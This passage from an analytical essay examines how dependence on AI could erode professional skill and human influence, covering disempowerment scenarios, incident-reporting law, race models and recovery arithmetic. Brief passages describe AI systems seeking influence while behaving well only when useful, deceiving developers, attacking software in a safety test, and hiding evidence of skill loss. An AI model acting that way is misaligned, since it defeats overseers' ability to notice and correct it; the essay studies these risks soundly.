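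At first, people would notice the gap and choose better targets. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct by their own reasoning, so they would give that work to AI too, with another measurable target. Christiano writes that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. People would really get richer for a while, and apparent prosperity is one of the easy targets. Well-informed people could honestly disagree about whether the situation was good.

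The second half of the essay describes a sudden breakdown. Some AI systems might seek influence for themselves and behave well only while that helped them. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems could fail together and leave people unable to recover. There would be an obvious event to investigate, but nobody would be in a position to learn from it.

In the comments on the essay, Christiano adds that the slow phase might look quite brief to an onlooker, and that in his median forecast people avoid catastrophe. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubts that the slow phase would be stable. He argues that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use the AI to repair the damage, and that people who had lost the power to repair it would soon lose everything else.

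*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might fail to stop the process even if they noticed it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century. The paper argues that this dependence keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want, and that its importance is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it.

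If AI did most of the work, that protection would weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters might try to protect their economic position through the law, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could lobby against them. People could keep a comfortable income while losing almost all say in economic decisions, and growth figures would stay high throughout. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent and might even end in human extinction. They argue from how incentives would work rather than from measurements of a decline already under way.

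Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a process that does end in an event. She contrasts the usual picture, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, with one in which smaller disruptions weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In her example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic instability and the loss of rights have been making one another worse. An investigator after the collapse would find the trigger, perhaps an attack on a power grid, and could easily mistake it for the cause, even though the same attack ten years earlier might have caused only a short disruption.

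These accounts are mostly about people losing influence over what happens, which they can do while keeping their skills. For example, a weaver can still weave after their employer buys a power loom. In the first half of Christiano's essay, human reasoning weakens only relative to AI, so people might think as well as they ever did. The second half comes closer to lost skill, because Christiano doubts that unaided people could withstand a widespread failure without a large and expensive effort to depend less on machines.

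Kulveit and colleagues describe one mechanism that is directly about skill, "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training staff for it and students stop choosing it, possibly years before AI can do the work. A study of AI users would not detect this form of never-skilling, because the people affected never entered the profession.

Lost skill is not on Kasirzadeh's list of risks, though it would fit her argument as another way for a society to become fragile. The experiments on programmers and students are therefore weak evidence for these scenarios, which could come true even if everyone kept their skills. Loss of skill and loss of influence could still reinforce each other. Employees who can't do the work without the AI have less bargaining power, and people with no say over how an organisation works can't insist on keeping their training.

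### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios because hardly anyone in them fights back. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

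Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and labour markets and will adopt AI at different speeds. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology exists, which could change how companies develop it or whether they finish it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". He thinks a future with reversals and conflict is more likely than a smooth worldwide slide, but he doesn't claim that resistance will succeed.

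If this is right, a slow loss might still produce events to investigate, such as strikes or riots. These have a date and a place, and governments often hold inquiries into them. Uneven adoption would also provide the missing comparison group. If one country's doctors relied on AI and a similar country's did not, researchers could test both.

The criticism is slightly too strong as a description of the two papers. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the gradual path zigzags, and she explains the dips as local recoveries within a worsening trend. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and organise. They allow for objections but expect them to fail.

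Their best reply is that resistance worked in the past because employers needed the strikers and states needed their citizens' taxes and military service. If AI can replace these people, a strike does the employer little harm. Countries that held back might also fall behind the others economically and militarily, as Christiano argues. Jedlička concedes part of this, accepting that some risks become clear only once a technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels, and that escaping earlier dangers doesn't guarantee escaping this one. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

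Resistance is an unreliable sign of lost skill. People protest when they lose jobs, pay or freedom. An accountant who keeps the same job and salary while software does the hard part has lost a skill but has no grievance, and may not notice the loss. The Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot did not think they had learned less. A union might even win a guarantee that its members will stay on to supervise the AI, which would protect their jobs but wouldn't keep them in practice. Jedlička's point about uneven adoption is more useful here because it doesn't depend on anyone being angry.

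### What the law counts as an AI incident

Several laws already require companies to report AI incidents, and their wording determines what investigators will hear about. A good test of that wording is whether it would cover a ten-year decline in doctors' ability to diagnose patients without AI.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that "indirectly" covers harm to patients whose doctors are out of practice because of an AI tool. But the definition still requires an incident or a malfunction, and the tool in this case has worked as intended for ten years.

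The deadlines also depend on an event. A company that sells a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident within fifteen days of learning about it, but a gradual decline has no obvious day to count from. If the AI missed a tumour and the doctor didn't catch the mistake, the company might have to report that one case, but the report would probably be about the software's error. Diagnostic software is also usually a medical device, and most reports of harm from devices fall under separate rules, which start from a problem with the device too.

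The AI Act's human oversight requirement fits slow skill loss better than its incident-reporting duty does. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. A regulator could use this requirement to ask whether a hospital's doctors can still judge the AI's output, without waiting for an incident. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025.

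California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within fifteen days. These incidents include theft of a model or loss of control over one, if either results in death or injury, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, "arising from a single incident". A slow decline in skill does not meet this definition, however many people it harms, because the harm does not arise from a single incident.

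No federal law in the United States sets a comparable duty. A law requiring companies to test their advanced models would not fill this gap, because testing a diagnostic model can show what the model can do but cannot show how well a doctor performs without it.

A voluntary reporting system could cover more cases. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a national hub for AI incident reports, modelled partly on the confidential system that NASA runs for American aviation. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report to it. The hub would use the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers "an event, circumstance or series of events". Ten years of declining skill could count as a circumstance if someone showed that the use of AI had led to harm. But someone would have to find the decline before they could report it. Existing public databases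 are even less likely to help because, as Croxton and colleagues point out, they rely mainly on incidents that the media have covered.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | Would a ten-year fall in unaided diagnosis count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to serious harm | Reporting duty applies to the most powerful general-purpose models; main high-risk rules facing delay | Probably not, unless a particular case led to harm |
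| California SB 53 | Specified failures of advanced models, including large-scale harm from a single incident | In force | No |
| Hub proposed by Croxton and colleagues | An event, circumstance or series of events that leads to harm | 2024 proposal | Possibly, if someone had already measured it |
| Aspen proposal for Utah | Direct harm from generative AI | 2026 proposal | Probably not |

### Investigators for AI

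The last proposal in the table borrows most openly from aviation. In spring 2026 the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, published a guide to investigating AI incidents by its fellow Michelle Sipics for the state of Utah. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, officials, developers and industry experts would look for root causes together, to prevent a repeat rather than punish anyone. Companies would pledge to publish what the investigators found, as the NTSB does.

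Utah is a natural place to try this. A 2024 law set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies test AI products with some relief from state rules. In return, the companies accept negotiated limits, safeguards and reporting requirements, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*. The Aspen guide argues that the office lacks a clear procedure for when one of these products goes wrong.

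The guide covers cases where an AI system causes direct harm through its development, use or output. That would include a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, but probably not a clinic's staff slowly forgetting how to manage without the chatbot. The pledge would also apply only to the companies in Utah's programme, and most of the tools people depend on at work come from outside it.

The office may have better ways to find slow effects than an incident procedure. It describes part of its job as studying how people in the state use AI, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* page, and it can do that without waiting for an accident. It already negotiates reporting requirements with each company, so it could ask for evidence on how users perform without the product. That would be a new use of the agreements, and it is not part of the Aspen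 proposal as StateScoop describes it.

An AI failure with a date and a place would be much easier to investigate than a slow loss of skill. If a model attacked a real software project during a safety test, for example, the organisation that ran the test and the company that built the model could both review the records of what it did and publish their findings. Neither would be as independent as a crash investigator, but they would know which model and which day to examine.

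They could also rerun the test with details changed to see whether the model behaved differently. Crash investigators can do something similar in a simulator, but nobody can rerun ten years of a country's medical training without the AI.

### Whether dependence would cause its own crashes

One objection is that a society that can't manage without AI will find out the first time the AI stops working. Outages would then provide the events to investigate that slow skill loss otherwise lacks.

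A slow process can end in a sudden failure. Chin gives the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost a trillion dollars in value. Automated trading had spread through the markets over years. Regulators investigated and traced the fall to one very large sell order and the reaction of high-speed trading programs to it. But a fall in share prices doesn't by itself lead anyone to ask the separate question of whether human traders could still have steadied the market.

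In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike's own analysis of the causes covered the update and how the company had tested it. That was the right place to look for the cause, and an outage at an AI supplier would probably lead to the same kind of inquiry. The supplier's failure would be obvious and recent, and a contract might entitle customers to compensation. A hospital claiming damages would have little reason to volunteer that its own staff should have coped better.

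Short outages are especially easy to blame on the supplier, because the work can often wait. If a law firm's drafting tool fails for an afternoon, the lawyers catch up the next day, and nobody learns whether they could have drafted the contract themselves. An outage shows how well people can work without the system only if they have to try and someone looks at how they did. Both happened at the accounting firm that dropped its software and during the outages at the customer-service company.

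Even then, an outage can reveal that nobody knows how to do a job at all, but it is very unlikely to reveal that everyone has become somewhat worse at it. A centre the size of those in the Polish study performs about 15 colonoscopies a week, so a week without AI would give it only 15 unaided results. It needs about 825 to detect a six-point fall reliably.

Outages would be more informative if they hit many organisations at once. Suppose an AI supplier fails for three days, and one hospital's emergency department keeps working while a similar hospital nearby has to send patients elsewhere. Both lost the same service, so the outage can't explain the difference. The cause might be staff numbers, better paper records or the doctors' skill, and an investigator would have a reason to check.

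Investigators of the Air France 447 crash could have stopped at the blocked speed probes, but the recordings and training files let them also examine why the pilots could not fly the aircraft without the automation. Investigators of an AI outage would need similar records, and a duty to examine the customer's lost skill as well as the supplier's fault.

Suppliers will also try to prevent outages, and the better they do it, the fewer warnings their customers get. Christiano thinks that, with AI failures generally, society may not respond until it gets a clear "warning shot", and that people who are good at stopping small failures early may never see a medium-sized one. The first serious failure could then be too large to recover from. Small failures are still worth stopping, but a long quiet period is poor evidence of safety.

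### When a clear warning changes little

Even an obvious disaster might not change behaviour if competitors have strong reasons to carry on. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this argument with a model of two rivals racing to build AI that can do everything people can. The first to deploy it wins most of the prize, but if the system turns out to be unsafe, the disaster hits both equally.

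In the model, the expected payoffs are

first to deploy = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second = SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of the prize, S the share that goes to the loser, π the chance that the system is safe, D the damage a disaster does to each rival, and I the cost of deploying. The damage term is the same in both lines. When a rival subtracts one from the other to decide whether to go first, it disappears, which leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I.

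For example, suppose the first side to deploy wins a prize worth 20 if the system is safe, and the other side gets nothing. Deployment costs 10, the chance that the system is safe is 80 percent, and a disaster would cost each side 100. The first to deploy can expect to lose 14 and the second to lose 20, so each prefers to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Now suppose a smaller accident convinces them that a disaster would cost each side 200. The expected losses rise to 34 and 40, so going first is still better by 6.

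A warning can even speed up the race, because the more each rival fears a disaster, the more it wants to get there before a competitor it considers less safe. If each believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the other's only 70 percent, the advantage of going first is 16 when the harm from a disaster is set at 100 and 26 when it is set at 200.

Tan concludes that a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could penalize only whoever deploys an unsafe system, or require the winner to share the prize. In the example, if the two sides split the prize equally, going first has no advantage and still means a loss of 10, so both would rather wait. The conclusion also depends on the race being under way and on the winner taking nearly everything. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which found that rivals who had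 not yet started racing could agree to hold back if the danger was large enough compared with the prize.

The argument applies only partly to lost skill. Tan's result requires a disaster that hurts the cautious as much as the reckless, but a hospital that has kept its doctors in practice can go on treating patients during an outage when its neighbour can't. It therefore gets some return on what it spent on practice, and after one bad outage other hospitals might copy it without any new law.

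Firms have less incentive to train people when others get the benefits. A firm that pays juniors to learn the work by hand may lose them to a competitor that trained nobody. If every firm reasons this way, each can recognise the danger to the profession and still leave training to others. Airlines face the same temptation, but a regulator can impose a training rule on all of them at once, so no airline loses business to a rival by complying.

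## Whether a society would notice in time to rebuild

A profession can overlook a loss of skill for years and still repair it, as long as enough people who have the skill remain to teach it. If the clock starts when newcomers stop learning the skill, the profession can recover if

detection lag + time to decide + time to retrain ≤ time until too few teachers remain

The right-hand side is the point after which a skill can't be recovered, at least for skills that people learn from other people. If experts stay in their jobs for decades and retraining takes six months, a profession could have a detection lag of twenty years and still have time to fix the problem.

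### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people in a profession work for 35 years, with equal numbers at every stage of their careers, so one in 35 retires each year. From year 0, AI does the work newcomers used to learn from, and none of them learns to do it unaided. The existing experts keep their skill until they retire. Training a new expert takes ten years, and at least a fifth of the original experts must remain throughout that time to teach.

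After t years, the share of the original experts still working is 1 − t/35, which falls to a fifth in year 28. Retraining must therefore start by year 18. If the profession, its schools and its regulators also need ten years to agree on a remedy and set it up, someone has to detect the loss by year 8. Airlines had to comply with the new training rule about ten years after the Colgan crash.

In year 8, 77 percent of the original experts are still at work, so it would be easy to find people who can do the job without AI. Almost half remain in year 18, the last year in which retraining can start. A shortage of experts would therefore become obvious too late to serve as a warning.

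The table changes one assumption at a time. Newcomers who learn the skill count as teachers.

| Change to the example | Too few teachers after | Retraining must start by | Loss must be detected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 28 | Year 18 | Year 8 |
| The response takes 5 years | Year 28 | Year 18 | Year 13 |
| Retraining takes 5 years | Year 28 | Year 23 | Year 13 |
| Careers last 25 years | Year 20 | Year 10 | Year 0 |
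| 2 percent of the remaining experts lose the skill each year | About year 24 | About year 14 | About year 4 |
| A tenth of newcomers still learn the skill | Year 31 | Year 21 | Year 11 |
| A fifth of newcomers still learn the skill | Never | No deadline | No deadline |

If careers last 25 years, the profession would have to notice the loss on the day it began. The deadline would also come sooner if the experts got out of practice, as Bainbridge's argument suggests they would.

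The last row is the most encouraging because if a fifth of newcomers learn the skill, the number of experts levels off at a fifth of its original size and there is no deadline. A society therefore only has to make sure that some people are always in practice. The one-fifth minimum is arbitrary. A profession with good textbooks might need fewer teachers, and one in which each trainee works beside an expert for years might need more.

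### Whether fewer future experts are starting out

In the example, newcomers still enter the profession but don't learn the skill. They may also not be hired at all. Rohde argues that when companies hire fewer people because of AI, fewer newcomers learn the practical, often undocumented knowledge passed on through apprenticeship. That argument is conceptual, but employment data from three countries show whether hiring of young people has fallen in jobs AI can do.

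*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed US payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other occupations. About half of that gap comes from growth in those other occupations.

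The same measure stood at 15 percent in July 2025. The gap grew mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. In their research summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge taught from books, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge acquired through practice and mentoring. If AI is the cause, employers are paying for experience while hiring fewer of the people who would otherwise acquire it.

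The researchers don't claim to show that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some of the differences began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but call the AI explanation flawed. However, the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a less likely explanation. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

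The French evidence points in a similar direction. *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, reports that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between companies that use AI heavily and other companies. A profession could therefore keep the same number of workers for years while their average age rose and fewer people trained to replace them.

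Canada's statistics agency studied monthly labour surveys up to August 2026 and found little sign that AI had reduced hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI might replace workers. If AI were the main cause, the second group should have seen the larger drop. In jobs that involve a lot of coding, the hiring rate for workers of all ages fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. But that rate had risen above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, and the study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi suggested that companies may have hired too many people then.

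An earlier study from the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed a job was to AI. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed workers in highly exposed occupations have had increasing trouble finding jobs compared with those in less exposed ones. It also found that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations began rising in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't explain all of the rise.

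The American study counts how many young people have jobs, while the French and Canadian ones count how many get hired, and each classifies occupations differently. Together they make it plausible that fewer future experts are starting out in some American and French occupations. They don't establish that this is happening in every country or show how much of the change AI caused.

Even the American gap would not by itself leave a profession without experts. If an occupation hired a fifth fewer newcomers and all of them learned the skill, it would eventually have four-fifths as many experts as before. The danger is in combining reduced hiring with never-skilling. If only a quarter of that smaller group learned to work unaided, the number of new experts would fall to a fifth of its old level, the minimum in the worked example. Employment statistics show the drop in hiring but not how many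 of the newcomers are learning the skill.

### A model in which lost skill stays lost

The worked example treats the number of teachers as the obstacle to recovery. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose another obstacle. In their mathematical model, people who have lost most of a skill relearn it so slowly that the loss is almost permanent. Two equations describe how human capability, H, and delegation, D, change over time:

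dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H runs from 0, where people can't do the work at all, to 1, where they have full skill. D is the share of tasks they hand to AI. In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by α. They learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, which is why (1 − D) appears, and they learn faster when they already know something. The small number ε, which the paper sets at 0.01, lets them learn a little even when they start with no skill, through schools or written material. The last term is forgetting, at a rate set by β.

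The second equation describes how people decide to delegate. K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H. When K is greater than H, people delegate more, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy one another. D̄ is the average level of delegation around them, and δ is the strength of this social pressure.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill. Which outcome they reach depends on where they start.

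Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people, with some random variation, to see what happens as AI improves. With K below 0.80, average capability ended above 0.80. It ended at about 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90 and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. They call 0.85 the critical threshold because capability fell most steeply near that value. Changing the assumptions moved the threshold to between about 0.82 and 0.92.

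The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 was already slightly better than they were. A group that started closer to full skill could live alongside a more capable AI without collapsing. The threshold therefore depends partly on the capability people start with.

It is also hard to apply to real AI. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing a model's scores on four tests by the scores of human experts. On that measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so AI would have crossed the threshold more than three years ago. But test scores don't measure how much of a lawyer's or doctor's job an AI can do.

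### Testing the claim that recovery takes centuries

Park and colleagues conclude that after ten years of delegation, a society would need centuries of practice without AI to get its skills back. Their first equation offers a way to check this. If people stop delegating altogether, D is zero, and the time they need to go from a capability of H₀ to H₁ is

t = [ln((H₁ + ε)/(1 − H₁)) − ln((H₀ + ε)/(1 − H₀))] ÷ [α(1 + ε)]

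With ε at 0.01, capability takes about 5.9/α to reach 0.8 from 0, and about 1.4/α from 0.5. People who have lost everything therefore need a little over four times as long to recover to that level as people who have lost half. The delay is serious, but the loss is far from permanent.

In the main simulations α is 0.05, so these times are about 119 and 27 steps. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 steps for getting from 0 to 0.5, whereas the equation gives about 92. The main text reports a recovery time of 78 for the same value of ε. The figure of 2,000 appears to come from assuming that people keep learning at their slow initial rate, but in the model they learn faster as they regain skill.

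The "centuries" could come from a different estimate of α. When Park and colleagues fitted the model to school mathematics scores, they got 0.013. If the unit is a year, climbing from 0 to 0.8 would take about 460 years. But by the same calculation, going from 0.5 to 0.8 would take 105 years. Children learn school mathematics from scratch in about a decade, so an α that low can't describe how fast people learn when taught.

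The trap in the model therefore depends on people continuing to delegate. Social pressure can keep them doing so even if the AI has gone. With K at zero, the second equation becomes

dD/dt = D(1 − D)(δD − γH)

When people have almost no skill, H is close to zero and the expression is positive, so delegation keeps rising towards 1. This would mean that people keep handing their work to a machine that can't do any of it. If an AI system actually shut down for good, its users would have to do the work themselves or leave it undone, and those who did it would start to learn.

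The social-pressure term makes more sense while the AI still works. A law firm whose juniors draft contracts without AI will be slower than its competitors, so each firm may keep delegating because the others do, even though it could relearn the skill.

The data behind the model are weak. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate from a single result, and almost any curve can fit one result. For education, they used the exam scores of Bastani's Turkish students and treated the lower scores as forgetting, but the students had failed to learn something new. For aviation, they assumed that if 38 percent of pilots fail a task, pilots' average capability has dropped by 38 percent.

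Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation. The model matches the scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. A separate straight line for each country fits even better but needs 30. Many other things changed in schools as the internet spread, and pupils who go online aren't necessarily delegating their mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that the model's fit doesn't establish cause, and that the threshold remains a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

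The model's link between recovery and ε is still useful. ε stands for the teachers, schools and records that survive when most people have stopped practising. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts recovery from 78 steps to 28. With ε at exactly zero, people who have lost all their skill never regain any, so whether a loss is permanent depends on whether any of these teachers, schools and records survive.

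### What past recoveries needed

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s. Satellite navigation had made it look unnecessary. The academy brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The Maryland newspaper *The Capital* reported that the academy asked for help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject.

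Recovery was easy because the skill had survived elsewhere. International training standards still required merchant ship officers to learn it, the textbooks were still valid, and governments still published the yearly tables of star positions that navigators use. Many older naval officers had also learned it as students. The Navy didn't have to detect the loss of training, because the academy had chosen to drop the course. Doctors at a hospital can slowly get worse at reading scans without anyone making such a decision. The new lessons were brief, so they don't show that the academy restored officers' earlier level of skill.

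Recovery was much harder for Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in the W76 nuclear warhead, which American submarines carry. The government stopped making it around 1989 and later needed more to refurbish old warheads. In March 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the nuclear weapons agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The loss delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost nearly $70 million.

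*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, an article published the same year in Los Alamos National Laboratory's weapons journal, explains part of the difficulty. When engineers rebuilt the process, the material came out wrong. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the process needed, and that modern suppliers' more thorough cleaning removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even better notes might not have mentioned it.

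The engineers recovered the process because they had modern chemistry, some old records and a government willing to pay. They also knew what the finished material should be like, so they could tell when they had failed. A profession that loses its judgement may not be able to tell. If nobody can recognise a good diagnosis without AI, it is hard to know whether a new training course is producing good doctors.

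Tasmania is a more doubtful case. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older layers but not in recent ones. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the island had too few people to maintain complicated skills.

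In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight, and a larger group is more likely to produce one of those. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

where a is how far a typical copy falls short, b is how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill declines if N is less than e^(a/b − 0.577). If a is eight times b, the group needs about 1,670 learners to maintain the skill. If better teaching reduces a to seven times b, about 620 are enough. A profession that trains fewer people can therefore still keep its skills if it teaches them better.

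Henrich's critics dispute that the model describes Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the islanders' tools were adequate for the way they lived, and that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the risks of their environment than on population. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists argued that the evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and complex technology. Henrich and other researchers have defended the link.

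If Tasmanians stopped fishing because hunting gave a better return, they chose to stop, and their case has little to do with irreversible skill loss. Nobody can now test whether they could have taken up fishing again. Tasmania is therefore poor evidence that societies lose useful skills for good, although the arithmetic of how skills are lost in copying may still apply to professions.

### Losing the authority to take work back

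A society can also keep the skill and lose the power to use it. Suppose a hospital's doctors read scans well, but insurers pay only for scans read by AI. More training would not help those doctors, who need the insurers to change their rules. A government minister might have the opposite problem, with the legal power to switch off the AI that runs the electricity grid but no engineers who could run the grid by hand.

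*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way to get it back. Handing work to machines does not by itself meet this definition, because people may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the system they use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A country whose doctors had forgotten how to read scans unaided would not be powerless if it could still order its medical schools to teach the skill, though rebuilding it would be slow and expensive.

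In the recovery condition, authority affects the time to decide. If nobody has the power to order retraining and pay for it, the decision is never made, and detecting the skill loss early doesn't help. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is mostly a loss of this authority.

Losing skill can weaken an official's authority even when the law stays the same. An official who can't judge an AI's advice may still have the right to reject it, but has no good grounds to and will take the blame if that turns out badly. After the official has approved everything for some years, the department may stop employing anyone who could prepare an alternative.

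Money could have the same effect. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions which lose their experts won't pay to replace them, because visible emergencies and AI systems that already do the work will compete for the money. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity passes the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These figures describe imagined future institutions and, like the worked example, are not a forecast. Governments do sometimes pay to recover lost expertise, as they did with Fogbank, but in that case they wanted the warhead and the missing material was holding up its production. A hospital whose AI works well has no similar pressure to act.

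### If the AI is the reason to rebuild

The worked example allows ten years for retraining because the AI keeps giving patients good diagnoses while a new generation of doctors learns. A society that discovers its AI systems are misaligned doesn't have that time, because it needs people who can check or replace the systems immediately.

The deadline is then the year when too few teachers remain or the year when people can no longer safely rely on the AI, whichever comes first. Suppose the AI in the example becomes unsafe in year 15. Deciding and retraining together take twenty years, so the profession would have had to detect the loss five years before it began. Only people who had stayed in practice all along would be ready in time.

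A misaligned AI could also make skill loss take longer to detect. Organisations may use AI to gather performance data, grade trainees and write reports for managers. If people's dependence on the system served its aims better, it might hide evidence that they were losing skill. If a city's hospitals couldn't function without it, the people in charge would hesitate to switch it off even after they had stopped trusting it, so it would not need to resist.

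### Whether AI could speed up relearning

AI might also make recovery much faster. A good AI tutor could shorten training and let a few experts teach many more people. In the worked example, cutting retraining from ten years to five moves the deadline for noticing the problem from year 8 to year 13. Requiring only a twentieth of the experts to remain, instead of a fifth, has almost the same effect. Making both changes moves the deadline to year 18, when the problem should be easier to see.

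Some AI tutors teach well, as an empathy coach did in Kumar's trial. But Bastani's guided chatbot did not raise exam scores, and neither experiment tested whether AI tutoring could restore a skill that a profession had lost.

Explanation is also only part of expert training. A surgeon has to operate, and a diagnostician has to see many patients, including some with rare diseases. Simulators can supply only some of this practice. Practice on real patients raises an ethical problem that gets worse as AI improves. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than a trainee, a hospital has to justify letting the trainee work without it.

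Written records help most with skills that people can put into words, such as celestial navigation. AI could keep far better records than the Fogbank workers did, including video and a log of every step. But once AI does most of the work, those records will show how the AI did it, and a person may not be able to follow the same method. The work will also change, so an accountant who relearned the methods of 2026 from an archive might not be able to take over the accounts of 2050.

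If people have to retrain because they no longer trust their AI, they can't safely rely on the same system to teach them. A tutor with the same hidden aims or faults could train doctors to miss the errors they most need to catch. A society could keep a separate tutor, perhaps an older, simpler system that runs offline. Someone with the skill would still need to check that the tutor teaches it correctly, so the society would need to build and test it while the original experts are still working.

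## Measuring skill without waiting for a failure

A country could test some of its doctors without AI every year to find out whether they are getting worse at working without it. Like a crash, a poor result would be dated, measurable evidence of a problem. But someone has to decide to hold the test, and nobody has to act on a poor result unless the people in charge have agreed beforehand who must respond.

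At least five kinds of measurement could provide the signal that a crash provides in aviation.

| Instrument | What it detects | How often it reports | Who could act | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test of a random sample | A change in a profession's average skill | Yearly, if someone pays for it | Licensing bodies and employers | How carefully people work on an ordinary day |
| Registry that records AI use | Differences in real results with and without AI | Monthly or quarterly | Hospitals and health ministries | Unaided skill where the AI is never off |
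| Population survey | General skills such as reading | Every three to ten years | Education ministries | Professional skills, and the cause of a change |
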